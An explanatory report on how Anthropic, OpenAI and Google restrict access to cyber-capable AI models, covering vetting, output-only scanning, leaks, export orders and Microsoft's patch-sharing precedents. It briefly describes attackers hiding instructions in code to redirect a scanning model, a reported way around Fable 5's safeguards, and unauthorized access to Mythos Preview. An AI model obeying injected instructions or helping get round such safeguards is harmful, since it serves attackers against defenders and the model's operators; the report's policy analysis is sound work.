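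Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep records of their use so that people can review activity that its automatic systems flag. Those records could describe flaws that nobody has fixed, which makes some customers reluctant to leave them with a supplier. Anthropic is developing an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention. Eligible customers could keep the data in cloud systems they control.

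### OpenAI's and Google's programs

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber mostly changes which tasks a model will help with. According to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI intended the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 on security work, but not much more capable.

OpenAI illustrates its access levels with a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for it. The same model writes one for a vetted defender, along with a vulnerable practice server to try it on, but it refuses to use the flaw to run a command on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program to do that and tests it on the practice server. OpenAI allows such attacks only with authorization.

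On 2 September, Google launched its Fairwind Program, which offers governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications companies and other priority defenders a restricted Gemini model and CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* tells applicants to contact their Google Cloud account team, which makes it easier for existing customers to get started. In July, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* noted that Google had not published selection criteria for an earlier model in the series. Fairwind's public description now lists some types of defender Google favors but doesn't explain how Google chooses among them.

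| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Google's Fairwind Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Identity or business checks, with more evidence for higher tiers | Identity checks, stricter for GPT-5.5-Cyber | Background checks on an organization's security and ethical record |
| Permitted uses | Defensive work, plus authorized test attacks in the upper two tiers | Defensive work, plus authorized test attacks with GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defense and academic research, including authorized simulated attacks |
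| Monitoring | Anthropic normally keeps records and reviews flagged use | OpenAI monitors for misuse | Members must track their employees' use |
| Reach | Individuals and organizations; about 200 organizations were in Glasswing in June | Growing in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | Over 650 partners, according to an automated summary by ThreatCluster, *Google Launches Fairwind Program with Advanced Cyber AI Models* (2026) |

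The numbers in the last row are not directly comparable, because a member of Glasswing might be Microsoft, while an individual admitted by OpenAI might be a student who reports bugs for rewards. OpenAI could therefore admit far more members and still protect fewer people.

### A patch without the model

Letting someone use a model like Mythos 5 is dangerous mostly because they can choose its task. Anthropic avoids this for some customers by giving them only the model's results. In August, it began using Mythos 5 in its scanning tool, Claude Security. A customer selects code, the model searches it, and the customer receives a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. For help installing a fix, they must use a model they already have access to, and a person must approve every patch.

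Security firms can offer similar services. Under the Cyber Verification Program's rules, a firm's staff may use Claude on a customer's behalf if they review the results and the customer never sees the model's raw output. With separate approval, a firm can also sell a defensive product that runs the model in the background, but not yet one that lets customers prompt the model. A small hospital could therefore benefit without being vetted or learning to use the model. Fairwind allows less of this, because members can give the model only to their internal security teams and cannot share or sell access.

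The output-only design prevents the simplest kinds of misuse. A criminal who signs up as a customer cannot point the model at a stranger's network or tell it to build an attack. Someone who steals a customer's password is limited to the same functions.

The results can still help an attacker. Claude Security is for scanning code the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source program into a repository they control. The tool would then list the program's flaws and suggest patches, and a downloadable model such as GLM-5.3 might be able to turn some of those into exploits. This misuse is hard to police because many honest companies have good reason to scan the open-source code in their products.

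Attackers could also hide instructions in code to try to redirect the model that scans it. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to keep the model on its assigned task. In a managed service, the security firm's employees still prompt the model directly, so some of the risk moves from the customer to the firm.

### What reaches everyone else

When members of an early-access program fix a vulnerability in Windows or Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits. A few hundred well-chosen members can therefore protect billions of people, but some of those people will gain much more than others.

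Suppose a hospital has 100 serious flaws in its systems, 60 of them in common products whose makers belong to the early-access program and 40 in specialized or privately written software. If the makers fix 80% of the 60 and the hospital installs half of those fixes, it closes 24 flaws. If it installs 90% of them, it closes about 43. If it still installs only half but joins the program, uses the model to find 80% of the other 40 flaws, and repairs half of those it finds, it closes 16 more, for a total of 40. In this invented example, the hospital gains slightly more from installing updates promptly than from joining the program. The example may overstate the benefit of joining, because a hospital often cannot change the software in its medical devices.

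Membership matters more to organizations that write much of their own software. IAPS points out that the government is responsible for finding and fixing flaws in systems its own programmers write. A repair to Windows does not fix a flaw in an agency's own benefits system. Some parts of the US government have used Mythos, though. In June, an official said Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified systems during an authorized test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

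Small organizations may be unable to afford the search even if a developer admits them. IAPS estimates that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Small organizations also need people who can judge the results and make repairs. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced a program that sends engineers, along with its models, to organizations that protect industrial equipment such as power grids and water systems. Ee and Kraprayoon had asked governments to do something similar. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

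Open-source volunteers can now get free scans from OSS Scanner, but they have to sort the findings themselves. In Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Garrity complains that this shifts the burden onto the people Glasswing was supposed to help. However, maintainers choose whether to sign up, and the scans may be worth the extra work for a project with a paid security team.

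Published fixes can also endanger people who update slowly, but there is little sign of widespread harm from this so far. In a September analysis, Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of 300 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Glasswing, according to The Hacker News. One was the Ghost flaw. The count leaves out unnoticed attacks, and downloadable models had only recently become good at writing exploits.

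### Members outside the United States

A foreign member can also lose access through no fault of its own. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

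In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It reviewed a demonstration and said the demonstration had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders had only Anthropic's account. If that account is right, the government had objected to a kind of request that defenders make every day.

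Access later returned, but some restrictions on foreign organizations may have lasted longer. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), says that until October only some vetted American organizations could use Mythos 5.1. A foreign power company that wants Specialized Access today must also accept US government involvement in its application. A state that distrusts Washington would probably prefer a downloadable Chinese model, even a somewhat weaker one, because nobody can switch it off.

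### Who should choose?

For two months after Glasswing's launch, organizations lobbied Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A security firm with the best model may find flaws and build products that its competitors cannot match, so a developer's choice of whom to admit can affect which firms succeed. Axios also notes that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from dangerous capabilities as they consider going public.

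The companies reply that they want many more people to have access. In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and that it was holding back because it lacked strong enough safeguards. OpenAI expects to broaden access as it gets better at checking who its users are and whether they have permission for their work. Anthropic's October tiers are evidence that it means to expand access. But none of this resolves the complaint that private companies decide who has to wait. Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but the rules do not mention an appeal to anyone outside the company.

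IAPS wants the US government to have a larger role. Its memo on differential access proposes a task force that includes intelligence agencies to identify where the models would help most. Officials would then negotiate access for federal agencies, contractors and operators of important infrastructure, covering future and cheaper models as well as the most powerful ones. The government would also search its own software for vulnerabilities and help operators find other protections where they cannot install patches. An earlier IAPS memo, *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, proposes grants and training for state and local governments, and incentives for developers to prioritize the most important defenders.

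These proposals would bring in knowledge that the companies lack, and voters can hold a government responsible for its choices, but not a company. However, a government will tend to protect its own country first, and the June order showed how abruptly a government can act. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. That process would govern which models are released, but not which defenders get them early. The executive order President Trump signed in June also deals with releases. According to CyberScoop, it set up a voluntary system for the government to review advanced models up to 30 days before the public gets them.

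As a smaller reform, developers could publish how many applicants they accept and reject in each country and industry, and let an independent body hear appeals. They could do this without naming members that might become targets.

### Leaks

Mythos Preview may have reached unauthorized users on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg reported that a few people in a private Discord group had been using it since then. One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and the group guessed where to find the model online using information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training company. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), they had not used it for attacks.

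That article and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* give much the same account, but they should not count as independent confirmation because Quiroz-Gutierrez relies on Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, and said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The report is credible, but Anthropic did not confirm in its statement that the group had gained access.

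If this account is accurate, the group could use the model but did not have a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access once it found them. Stricter vetting of Glasswing's members would not have stopped someone who got in through Anthropic's own contractor.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. Arithmetic supports his general point. If 5,000 people have access, and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. Limiting a red team to 75 users reduces the risk from that organization, but the total risk grows as more organizations join. Lindner also concluded that China must already have broken in, but a chat group's success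 doesn't show that.

Since 2008, Microsoft has used its Active Protections Program to give security companies details of flaws shortly before it releases the patches, so that their products can block attacks sooner. In March 2012, code for attacking a flaw in Windows' Remote Desktop feature appeared on a Chinese website within days of the patch. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognized data from his report in the code. Microsoft traced the leak to a Chinese member of the program, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, and expelled the company for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

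The second case is less certain. In July 2025, attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, about a day before Microsoft released its first patches for them. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether the details had leaked through the program. The timing is suspicious, but the attackers could have found the flaws themselves or learned of them another way.

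A leaked flaw loses most of its value as people install the fix, whereas someone with access to a model can keep finding new flaws until the developer notices. But Microsoft could not take back the details once they leaked. Akrites and Gold Eagle are more like Microsoft's program than Glasswing is, because they also collect reports of unfixed flaws and pass them to many organizations.

After the SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stopped giving some Chinese companies sample attack code before patches were released. Instead, they would get a written description at the same time as the patch. Microsoft had reason to be cautious, because Chinese law requires companies to report newly discovered flaws to the government. But those companies' customers may now have to wait longer for protection.
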